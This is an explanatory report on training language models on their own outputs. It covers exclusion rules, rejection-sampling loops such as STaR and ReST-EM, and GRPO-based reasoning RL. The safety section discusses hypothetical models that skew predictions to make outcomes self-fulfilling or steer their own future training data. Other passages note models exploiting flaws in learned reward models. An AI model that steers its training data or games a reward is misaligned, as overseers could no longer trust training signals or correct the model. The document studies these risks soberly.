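# How much frontier AI capability depends on training models on their own outputs

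## What counts as a model's own output, and why might a developer exclude it?

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing by having it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to make the right token more likely. In the early years, people had written nearly all of that text. Developers now add a good deal of text written by language models, including the model being trained: worked solutions, dialogues, rewritten web pages and long stretches of reasoning. Some AI safety researchers see a reason to stop or at least restrict this practice. How much capability that would sacrifice depends first on what counts as a model's own output.

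### Where model-written text enters training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, typically trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Some model-written text gets in by accident, because chatbots wrote part of what is now on the web. Developers also deliberately add synthetic corpora, meaning pretraining text that a model wrote or rewrote.

Mid-training follows pretraining, though the term has no settled meaning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and final tuning, shorter than the former and longer than the latter, with extra code, mathematics and instruction-style text mixed into general data. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists the use of large-scale synthetic data among the stage's aims. In *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly published family of models, mid-training used 100 billion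 tokens. One synthetic mathematics collection supplied 10.7% of them, and two instruction collections labelled synthetic supplied another 6.1%. However, "synthetic" does not always mean that a model wrote the text. Flan, the larger of the two instruction collections, consists mostly of older human-made datasets that its compilers used templates to recast as instructions.

The base model is the model after pretraining (including mid-training) and before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

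Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes that by continuing next-token training on chosen examples of prompts and responses. The Olmo 3 recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses and itemises, has 2.1 million such examples. About 302,000 of them come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so the recipe trains an open model partly on a commercial model's responses. It then trains the model on about 150,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

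In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model produces the training text during training. Text sampled from the current version of the model is called on-policy data. *WildTrace* (2026) took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model through the whole sequence. In the RL stage, the training program drew eight responses to each prompt from the current model, scored them, and moved the parameters towards responses that scored above their group's average and away from those below it. If all eight score the same, the prompt has no effect on the parameters. The scores come from a verifier, which is a program, answer key or model that judges whether an output is correct. The method is called reasoning RL when the responses contain a chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) and the reward depends on whether the final answer passes the verifier. A developer who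 objects to who or what wrote an SFT dataset can commission another one, but this isn't possible in RL because the method requires sampling from the model being trained.

### Whose text it is

"Own outputs" here means text written by the model being trained or by an earlier model from the same developer. The stage at which a text is used in training doesn't determine which model or person wrote it. The current model writes the responses used in RL and in rejection sampling, where the developer generates several responses to a prompt, keeps only those a verifier accepts, and usually fine-tunes the model on them. An earlier in-house model can write SFT answers or a synthetic corpus for its successor.

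A model's own outputs do not include text from another developer's model. Training on such text is one form of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another. Machine-generated text scraped from the web is harder to classify because pages rarely indicate which model, if any, wrote the text. A crawl can therefore collect a developer's own outputs along with other developers' outputs.

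Human-written text selected by a model is a borderline case. For example, a developer may have a model score human-written pages for quality and keep the top tenth. The model wrote none of this text, but its judgement determines what its successor is trained on. Counting such text as human seems the workable choice, because a ban on it would also rule out the spam filters and quality classifiers that web-scale pretraining relies on. But this still allows a model to influence later training through selection alone.

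Text that a model drafts and a person edits can be mistaken for human writing. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, one of the sources for the safety argument below, ends with a disclosure that GPT-4 wrote most of its text, while a human supplied the ideas, chose among the continuations and endorsed the result. A crawler would label it as an essay by a person. It makes sense to class such text as model-written because the model wrote most of the words. Below, "machine-generated" means written by a language model, which excludes output from ordinary programs, such as a script that prints arithmetic exercises with their answers.

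### Three exclusion rules

Under narrow exclusion, a developer does not train on samples from the model currently in training. Under lineage exclusion, the developer does not train on text from any of its own models. Under total exclusion, it does not train on any machine-generated text.

| Practice | Narrow | Lineage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning RL | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
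| Rejection sampling from the current model | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| SFT on answers from the developer's previous model | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Synthetic corpus from an earlier in-house model | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Training on a rival's outputs | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Scraped pages by unidentified models | allowed | forbidden if in-house | forbidden |
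| Human text that a model filtered | allowed | allowed | allowed |

A developer could technically satisfy narrow exclusion by freezing a copy of the model, sampling a million solutions from the copy, and starting a fresh run on them. The new model would then learn from a nearly identical model instead of from itself. Even with copying, though, narrow exclusion rules out RL on language. Lineage exclusion also rules out training on the copy's solutions, and a developer could mostly enforce it from its own records. Total exclusion is harder, since it requires telling human from machine text across the whole web, or else giving up recent text.

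### The safety reason

The argument for exclusion comes from work that treats a language model as a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the training corpus to footage from a set of cameras. The model learns to predict what the cameras recorded, and its predictions cannot change the recording. If the model skewed one prediction to try to make the text that follows easier to predict, that prediction would be less accurate and later ones would not improve, because the text that follows already exists. Training on a fixed corpus therefore discourages this skewing.

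A forum *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" builds on this point by arguing that a predictor of sufficiently varied text will have no standing preferences about the outside world, even when it predicts the words of characters who do. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own predictions. They value this property because such a predictor has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

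Without it, a predictor may favour self-fulfilling prophecies. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, people trade on a model's stock forecasts, and the model takes this into account. It forecasts a fall, the holders sell, and the price falls. The forecast is accurate, but it helped cause the fall. Their deeper worry is that such a system would favour predictable worlds, which are not in general good ones.

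Putting a model's outputs back into its training data weakens the argument's premise, because the recorded data now depend on the model. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) write the data distribution as D(θ), a function of the deployed parameters θ, whereas textbook machine learning treats it as fixed. They include language models that generate and select their own training data as an example of this dependence. In principle, such a model can reach low error by predicting better or by making its future data easier to predict.

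How strongly training rewards this kind of steering depends on the method. Fine-tuning on returned samples treats each batch as fixed during parameter updates, so it gives no direct credit for having shaped the batch. RL does give that credit, because it scores a whole sampled sequence and strengthens the early tokens that led to a good ending. The *FAQ* draws the same contrast with a hypothetical predictor that earns points for correct predictions over an entire episode. Ordinary predictive loss penalises an early prediction that the model distorts for later gain, while the episode-wide reward permits it. If this is right, reasoning RL is the practice furthest from the safe case.

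Hubinger and colleagues note that something similar to self-reference can arise when a model's close predecessor has influenced the data, which counts against the frozen-copy loophole and in favour of lineage exclusion. They add that a model might treat its own predictions as correlated with those of other models trained in similar ways. If so, a rival's outputs also carry some risk, and only total exclusion would address it. The *FAQ* presents text from other models as less of a concern. It says a predictor that learns from another predictor's chess moves would "maybe" or "probably" stay goal agnostic, provided the rest of its training data is broad.

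These arguments have little experimental support, and their proponents hedge them heavily. A fixed corpus contains no case in which the model's prediction changed the outcome, so training on it neither rewards nor penalises attention to consequences. Rubi and Johannes therefore think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* says that nobody knows how model-written data affects this property, in theory or in practice. It also questions whether exclusion would be enough, because larger models trained on human text often come to recognise that they are generating text. The post includes no reproducible demonstration of this, though commenters asked for one. People who take the predictor argument seriously do not all conclude that a developer should exclude model-written text. The same post raises the possibility of adding more of it, chosen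 to shape a model's expectations about how models behave. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* proposes compressing a 30,000-token prompt into a single special token by training the model on the answers it would have given with the prompt in place. Narrow exclusion would forbid this, since it trains the model on its own outputs.

This concern is easily confused with two others. The first is about what values models pass to their successors, whether or not any model steers the process. Pope, in the research agenda *Supervising AIs improving AIs*, tentatively judges that AI systems improving their successors is riskier through training data than through architecture, because current models get most of their behaviour from data. The second concern is that the loop degrades the model or runs away. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers some reassurance. In his simplest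 model, each round of retraining produces α times a stable signal that does not depend on the model, plus β times the current model's prediction. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.8, the distance to the stable signal shrinks by a fifth each round, and about 11% of it remains after ten rounds. If β is 1 or more, the loop no longer settles by itself, but a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions makes it converge to the signal's direction. So retraining can still track a signal independent of the model even when the model's own predictions dominate the loop. The result covers only where retraining settles, and does not establish whether a model learns along the way to take account of its own influence.

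### How to measure what exclusion costs

How much capability a developer loses by excluding data depends on what replaces it. If a developer deletes 100,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems and replaces them with nothing, the model may get noticeably worse at mathematics. If the developer pays people to write 100,000 solutions of similar quality, the loss may be mainly financial. If it buys solutions from a stronger rival, which lineage exclusion allows, the model could even improve.

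The most direct measure is the difference in benchmark score, in points, between a model trained with the excluded data and one trained without it. Points are easy to read, but the same number of points can represent different amounts of improvement. A rise from 40% to 50% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both ten points, yet the second removes ten of the eleven remaining errors in every hundred questions.

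For tasks with a verifier the score often takes the form of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the standard way to estimate it. Draw n answers, with n at least k, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of k-sized draws that contain no correct answer. With four samples of which one is correct, pass@1 is 0.25. There are six ways to pick two of the four, three of them miss the correct one, and pass@2 is therefore 0.5.

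At a more realistic size, 50 correct answers out of 200 again give a pass@1 of 0.25, and a pass@10 of about 0.95. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.94 for this case, which matches the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10; the 2021 paper warns that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. The estimate also assumes that the n answers are independent draws for the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes a misuse in which n is the number of test cases for a single answer.

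A wide gap between pass@1 and pass@10 means the model can often find a correct answer in ten attempts but does not reliably give one on the first. A developer with a verifier can pick out the correct answers and train on them.

Gains on different benchmarks can't be added together, so comparing methods requires a common unit. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. They include data generation among the enhancements it covers. Most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, though they derived these figures from published results rather than their own experiments.

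Months of delay measure the loss by how much later a developer under an exclusion rule would reach a level of ability that it would otherwise have reached today. This is the figure that matters most to a company or government weighing such a rule. It is also the least certain, because it depends on how fast the field is moving and how quickly the developer finds a substitute.

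## How can a model improve by training on its own filtered answers?

In rejection sampling, a developer fine-tunes a model on whichever of its own answers a verifier accepts. This becomes a loop when the fine-tuned model generates the answers for another round. Researchers published several versions of this loop between 2017 and 2023, which differ in how they sample answers, what checks them, and which model each round of fine-tuning starts from.

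### Versions of the loop

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described an early version, called expert iteration, which trained a program to play Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. The "expert" is a tree search, which simulates 10,000 continuations from a position and picks the move it explored most. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to predict the search's choices without looking ahead. The search then uses the network's predictions to decide which moves to explore first. This makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

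The search won 97% of games against the plain version when the network guided it, but only 56% when it instead ran twice as many simulations without the network. The final program, trained without human games, won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0 with the same number of simulations per move. MoHex 1.0 was then the latest publicly available version of the tournament champion.

In expert iteration, the network learns from every move the search recommends, with no filtering. These moves are better than the network's own choices because the search looks ahead. The methods for language models mostly replace the search with sampling and a check.

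Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with about ten worked examples and a large set of questions that had known answers but no worked solutions. The model writes one chain of thought per question by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. If the final answer is right, the chain enters the training set. If it is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in its prompt as a hint, a step they call rationalization. If the second attempt succeeds, it enters the training set without the hint, as if the model had reasoned unaided. Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original pretrained model.

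Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, dropped both the hint and the repetition. They fine-tuned a model on human-written solutions, drew up to 100 random samples per problem from it, and removed those with wrong answers or wrong arithmetic. Of the rest, they kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the base model on the human solutions and the kept samples. This method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes RFT with samples from a teacher model such as GPT-4, which makes it distillation rather than a model learning from itself.

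*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward model, a network that scores each translation, because translation has no answer key. In a Grow step, the current model generates a large batch of translations. Several Improve steps then fine-tune the model on the samples that score above a threshold, which rises with each step (such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9). Generating the batch takes a lot of compute, but the same batch is used for several rounds of training.

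In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) adapted ReST to tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. They called the method ReST-EM, after the expectation-maximization algorithm in statistics. Because answers score only 0 or 1, there is no threshold to raise, so each batch gets one fine-tuning step. They also left human solutions out of the training set and restarted from the base model each round. Restarting made little difference on the coding benchmark they trained for, but gave much better results on one they had not trained for.

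| Method | Samples per problem | Check | Each round starts from | Human solutions in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint | answer key | original model | no |
| RFT | up to 100 | answer key and arithmetic | base model (one round) | yes |
| ReST | many | learned reward model | previous model | yes |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | answer key or unit tests | base model | no |

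In STaR, RFT and ReST-EM, one copy of the model generates a fixed dataset and a fresh copy trains on it, so the frozen-copy loophole in narrow exclusion allows all three.

### Why keeping only correct answers raises the success rate

The argument in Singh and colleagues is easiest to follow for a single problem x. Let p_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ writes answer y, and let r(y) be 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 otherwise. The success rate is

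J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y|x) r(y).

The sum runs over every possible answer, far too many to list, so the method works with a lower bound. Take any probability distribution q that covers only correct answers. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), which gives

log J(θ) ≥ Σ_y q(y) log [p_θ(y|x) / q(y)].

The expectation step holds the parameters at their current value θ_t and picks the q that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. That choice is

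q_t(y) = p_θt(y|x) r(y) / J(θ_t),

which is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers deleted and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. Putting q_t into the bound gives exactly log J(θ_t), so at this point the bound equals the true value. Sampling from the model and throwing away the failures is a way of drawing from q_t.

The maximization step holds q_t fixed and changes θ to raise the bound. The only part of the bound that depends on θ is Σ_y q_t(y) log p_θ(y|x), which is the ordinary fine-tuning objective on the kept samples. If fine-tuning raises the bound, the success rate rises too, because the old bound equalled the old log J and the new log J is at least the new bound.

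Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 15% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and fails otherwise. If the filter keeps only correct answers, the kept samples are 75% A and 25% B. A model that reproduced this mix perfectly would go from a 20% success rate to 100%. It would still use A three times as often as B, since the filter treats all correct answers alike. A method that the model never uses would not appear in the kept samples. Whether this limits such training to what the base model can already do is disputed, and is discussed later.

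The guarantee covers only the training problems, and a model could reach 100% on those by memorizing the kept solutions. Only experiments can show whether the gain carries over to new problems. The guarantee also assumes that there are enough samples to represent q_t and that fine-tuning improves on the current model. Fine-tuning may not do so in ReST-EM, because each round starts again from the weaker base model.

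### What the verifier contributes

If the verifier accepts everything, q_t is the model's current distribution. The model already fits that distribution perfectly, so training on the samples changes it only through random noise in the batch. When the verifier does filter, whatever the model learns therefore comes from the selection.

Marking an answer correct provides log2(1/p) bits of information, where p is the fraction of the time the model solves the problem. That is about 3.3 bits for a problem it solves 10% of the time and about 0.15 bits for one it solves 90% of the time. The same quantity is the KL divergence, the standard measure used in the derivation, of the model's distribution after filtering from its distribution before.

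*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training Meta's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on code it had generated itself did not help and could even make the model worse. Meta then ran the generated programs and used the results to tell working code from broken code. The report presents this execution feedback as the remedy but gives no scores with and without it, so it supports the claim that the feedback helps but doesn't show by how much.

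For mathematics, Meta kept solutions that reached the known answer, asked Llama 3 itself to judge whether the steps were valid, and trained reward models to detect wrong intermediate steps. On harder problems it used a tree search guided by those reward models, which is close to expert iteration. For tool use, such as calling a search engine, Meta did not use rejection sampling (filtering the model's own samples) because it saw no gains on its benchmarks.

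The information used to filter answers can also come from the model itself. Singh and colleagues describe earlier work that had no answer key and kept the answers that a majority of samples agreed on. This can work when the model's wrong answers differ from one another while its correct answers agree, because the majority answer is then more reliable than a single sample. It fails when the model makes the same mistake in most samples, because the filter then keeps the wrong answer.

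In most of these experiments, though, the verifier is an answer key or a set of tests that people wrote. So people still have to supply the final answers or tests, but no longer full solutions.

### Which problems enter the data

A problem contributes to training only if at least one sample passes the check. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten samples, that chance is about 65% for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and about 10% for one it solves 1% of the time.

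| Solve rate | Chance of entering, 10 samples | Average correct solutions in 10 | Chance of entering, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 10% |

Easy problems are more likely to enter the training set, and each also contributes more correct solutions, which increases the bias toward them. On average, a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies 90 times as many correct solutions as one it solves 1% of the time. So most of the training text covers what the model can already do, where a correct mark provides the least information.

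This weighting follows correctly from the derivation. Applying the same argument to the average success rate over a set of problems weights each problem by how often the model currently solves it. The average can then rise because the model gets better at easy problems without improving on hard ones.

With 100 attempts per problem, a model will solve 63% of the problems on which a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but most of the computation goes into extra solutions to easy problems. Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most 10 of the solutions found in 32 samples per mathematics problem. With that cap, a problem the model solves 90% of the time contributes, on average, about 31 times as many solutions as one it solves 1% of the time, instead of 90 times as many.

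Rationalization gives the model the correct answer as a hint on questions it failed. In STaR's best run on commonsense questions, the model's unaided attempts covered 78.2% of the training questions, and hints added another 8.5%. But a model that already has the answer can reach it without a valid argument. Singh and colleagues later found in preliminary tests that hints produced many more false positives, meaning solutions with a correct final answer but faulty reasoning.

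False positives, solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, are a general hazard with hard problems. Suppose a model can work out a five-option multiple-choice question 2% of the time and guesses the rest of the time. About 20% of the guesses will pass the check, so only about 9% of the kept solutions will contain sound reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues tried random sampling in place of hints, it produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those they trained without hints or extra samples. Yuan and colleagues, who used stronger models and also checked the arithmetic in each step, did not have this problem at a similar level of randomness.

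*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measured how unevenly STaR trains on different questions. Over ten rounds on a set of science questions, STaR trained once or twice on each of the hardest questions it had solved, and 10 to 13 times on each of the easiest. The imbalance persisted, with 91.2% of the questions in the most heavily used quarter still in that quarter three rounds later, across six datasets.

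Their remedy first takes the questions that the model has gone longest without attempting, and breaks ties in favour of those it solved least often. Used alone, this ordering raised the rate of false positives by 9% on average, as judged by GPT-4o. They therefore made the program mark only part of the queue as attempted, starting from the top. The share it marks is the square of the model's current accuracy on its training questions, so at 50% accuracy it marks the top quarter. The remaining questions, which tend to be easier, stay near the front and soon come round again. As accuracy rises, the program marks a larger share.

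AdaSTaR had the best test accuracy on all six benchmarks and used on average 58.6% less training computation than the most accurate competing method. The main experiments used models of about 3 billion parameters, with some checks on a 7-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems. They show that the bias towards easy problems wastes computation, and that a developer can correct much of it using solve rates already recorded.

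### What the experiments gained

Each of the original papers compared its method with something, but not with the same thing.

| Method | Model and test | Baseline | With own filtered outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | GPT-J 6B, CommonsenseQA | 60.0% (trained on final answers) | 72.5% |
| STaR | GPT-J 6B, GSM8K | 5.8% (trained on final answers) | 10.7% |
| RFT | LLaMA 7B, GSM8K | 35.9% (trained on human solutions) | 41.7% |
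| RFT | LLaMA 13B, GSM8K | 43.0% (trained on human solutions) | 49.1% |
| RFT | LLaMA 33B, GSM8K | 54.6% (trained on human solutions) | 54.5% |
| ReST | translation model, German to English | 70.9 (trained on human translations) | 83.1 |
| ReST-EM | PaLM 2-L, MATH, vote over 64 samples | 44.0% (base model) | 48.8% |

CommonsenseQA consists of five-option questions about everyday situations. GSM8K has 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems in grade-school arithmetic, and MATH has competition problems.

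The STaR gains look the largest, but they combine the effect of reasoning before answering with the effect of training on the model's own text. The baseline model learned to answer directly, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on human-written reasoning, which would have separated the two effects. STaR also reports the best result after running the loop until it levelled off, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. Even so, its 6-billion-parameter model came within half a point of the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size that was trained on final answers.

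The ReST scores come from the same kind of reward model that selected the training data, so some of the rise may reflect text that the reward model overrates instead of better translation. With three Improve steps, and the best of 200 candidates chosen for each sentence, the system reached the maximum score and scored higher than the human reference translations. The translations may have been excellent, or the reward model may have missed their flaws. Gulcehre and colleagues also asked human raters, who judged ReST's translations better than the supervised baseline's. An online RL method with a similar amount of data scored only 71.6, but that was one implementation from 2023, which is too little evidence to compare the two approaches in general.

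RFT gives the cleanest measure of how much a model's own outputs add to human solutions, because both training sets it compares include the human solutions. Adding the model's outputs raised scores by about five or six points for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, but did not help the 33-billion-parameter model. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. The largest model solved its training problems on 88.7 of 100 attempts, but these contained only 2.78 distinct solutions per problem, compared with more than 5 for the smaller models. More sampling also had diminishing returns. Going from 1 to 100 samples per problem raised the 7-billion-parameter model's distinct solutions per problem only from 1.17 to 5.25.

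Strong models can also benefit. On harder tests, Singh and colleagues found that larger models gained more. On MATH, ReST-EM added 5.94 points for the smaller PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it added 5.6 points for a small coding model and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. The gain probably depends on how hard the problems are for the model. A model of any size can learn little from a problem it already solves 89% of the time.

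"Beyond Human Data" reports the most direct comparison between training on human text and training on model text. The experiment used about 5,000 MATH questions for which PaLM 2-L had produced at least one correct solution. One copy of the model trained on a single human-written solution per question, and another on a single model-written solution, picked at random from the correct ones. The copy trained on model-written solutions scored higher on the test. Using several solutions per question and running three rounds of the loop raised the score further.

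To explain why a model learns more from its own correct solutions than from a person's, Singh and colleagues hypothesize that its own solutions are closer to what it would write anyway. A human solution may skip steps the model needs or use an unfamiliar style, and fine-tuning then partly trains the model to imitate features that don't make its answers more correct. If they are right, a developer who replaced every model-written solution with a human one would get a less capable model, even if the human solutions were just as numerous and correct.

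The same experiments suggest that a model's own outputs are not always the best machine-written text to train it on. PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own. LLaMA 7B gained 5.8 points on GSM8K from its own samples and 13.4 from a pool that included samples from other LLaMA models. The pool had more than twice as many distinct solutions per problem, and it also improved the 33-billion-parameter model, which had gained nothing from its own samples. Lineage exclusion would still forbid training on these other models' outputs, because the PaLM 2 models share a developer, as do the LLaMA models.

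### Where further rounds stop helping

None of these loops improved indefinitely. PaLM 2-L scored 41.0% on MATH after the second round of ReST-EM and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made test results worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests overfitting. APPS has 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH, so the model learns all it can from them sooner.

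Training over several rounds helps more than drawing one larger sample. When Singh and colleagues drew three times as many solutions at once and trained for a single round, PaLM 2-L scored 40.3%, below its score after two rounds of the ordinary loop. A better model solves problems that its predecessor could not, and those solutions enter the next round's training data. But the problem set stays the same, and the model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

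A model can be too weak to improve this way. GPT-2 solved too few arithmetic problems for STaR to start improving it. As recently as 2025, Koh and colleagues found that no STaR-based method improved Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, and switched to a different model for that benchmark.

The loop also discards every wrong answer, and on hard problems most of the model's answers are wrong. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the usual loop but also trains a second copy of the model as a verifier, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. For each new problem, the first copy writes 64 candidate solutions and the verifier picks one. With Llama 2 models, accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher in mathematics than with earlier self-training and verification methods, and 4 to 12 points higher in programming. Some of this gain comes from the extra computation at the time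 of use, since the self-training baselines had one attempt per problem. A fourth round of the loop on a set of short Python tasks added just 0.3%.

*EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A plausible reason is that the model trains only on its successes, so the solutions kept from a problem it fails nine times in ten look just as confident as those from a problem it always gets right.

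More recent work combines the loop with online RL, which trains on samples from the current model, whereas ReST-EM keeps the sampling model frozen for a whole round. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses reward-based filtering to choose promising beginnings of solutions, then has the current model write new endings and applies RL to those endings. The model therefore no longer imitates the filtered samples directly. *ReST-RL* outperformed two standard online RL methods on several coding benchmarks.

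## How does reasoning RL use the model's own outputs, and what did it add?

In reasoning RL, the model learns from both its right and wrong answers, and it writes new answers after each small update, over thousands of steps. Rejection sampling instead discards every wrong answer and trains on a fixed batch of right ones. In competition mathematics, reasoning RL has raised the share of problems that models solve from about a quarter or less to about three quarters.

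### One training step

A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced ("policy" is the RL term for the model being trained). For each question q, the model writes a group of G responses, and the verifier gives response i a reward r_i. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of its group to get an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

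In a group of eight responses, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

Training adjusts the parameters θ to increase an objective, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, write in this form:

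J(θ) = average of min[ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The average is over questions and responses. The ratio ρ_i is the probability of response i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. This ratio starts at 1, and increasing J raises it for correct responses and lowers it for wrong ones.

The clip function limits how far one batch can move the model. If ε is 0.2, a correct response gets no further push once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. Developers disagree about how much restraint they need. Guo and colleagues used a small penalty and replaced the reference model with the latest one every 400 steps. Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Magistral*, dropped the penalty because the model drifted far from its starting point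 anyway. They also raised the upper clipping limit because a low limit restricts rare tokens most. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2%, while one with an 80% chance can rise to 96%.

At the start of an update, every ρ_i is 1, and GRPO moves the parameters in the direction of the average of A_i ∇ log π_θ(o_i|q). Here o_i is response i, and ∇ log π_θ(o_i|q) is the parameter change that would make it more likely. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes on accepted answers, uses the same formula but replaces A_i with 1 for each correct response and 0 for each wrong one. In the example, GRPO's weights are +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one.

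GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so faulty steps in a correct response become more likely and sound steps in a failed one become less likely. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is meant to avoid this by training a second network, usually of similar size, to predict the final reward from a partial response. That prediction is difficult when a model often revises its early steps. In a test on MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, Guo and colleagues found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with PPO's usual settings and nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO saves the memory the second network would need, but as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run it with many more samples per prompt, because each response is judged only against the others for that prompt.

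Some of the training text is not strictly on-policy, because an earlier version of the model wrote it. For speed, Guo and colleagues generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the model had already been updated 15 times since writing the responses. Mistral's system updates the model's parameters mid-response, so several successive versions may write parts of one response. Narrow exclusion forbids the text in both cases, because every version is the model in training.

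### Why some groups teach nothing

When all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every r_i − mean(r) is zero. This is why such a group has no effect, apart from any pull towards the reference model. How strongly the other groups push depends on how many responses are correct:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
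| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

This largely removes rejection sampling's bias towards easy problems. In GRPO, a problem the model always solves contributes nothing, and a rare success on a hard problem gets the largest positive weight.

Very hard problems often give no training signal. A group of eight attempts gives none about 43% of the time when the model solves the problem in one attempt out of ten, and about 92% of the time when it solves it in one out of a hundred. Developers therefore select problems by difficulty. In *Lecture 5* of his course on this kind of training, Lambert reports that many keep problems with a pass rate of roughly 20% to 80%.

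Rastogi and colleagues began with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000. They removed about 200,000 that were incomplete or had answers a program could not check. An earlier Mistral model then graded the difficulty of the others by attempting each one 16 times, and the team removed those it never solved or nearly always solved. This first grader would have rejected many hard problems as unsolvable, so the team used RL on the remaining problems to train a stronger grader, which regraded the whole original set. They also removed problems where most of the grader's samples agreed on an answer that differed from the official one, which they assumed was probably wrong. So even where people wrote the problems and answers, models strongly influenced which ones the new model learned from.

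Reasoning RL also helps only models that already have some success at the task. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) contrasts RL with fine-tuning on worked solutions, which contain the right answer whether or not the model could have found it. Lambert suggests that reasoning RL became practical only with base models from about 2024 onwards.

### R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the best-known test of reasoning RL without prior fine-tuning. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. A short prompt told the model to reason first and then answer. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. Fixed rules determined both halves, for example by comparing a number with the answer key or running a program against tests. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at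 this stage because they had seen models exploit flaws in such reward models.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 16 of its own responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. At $2 per GPU hour, the run cost about $202,000.

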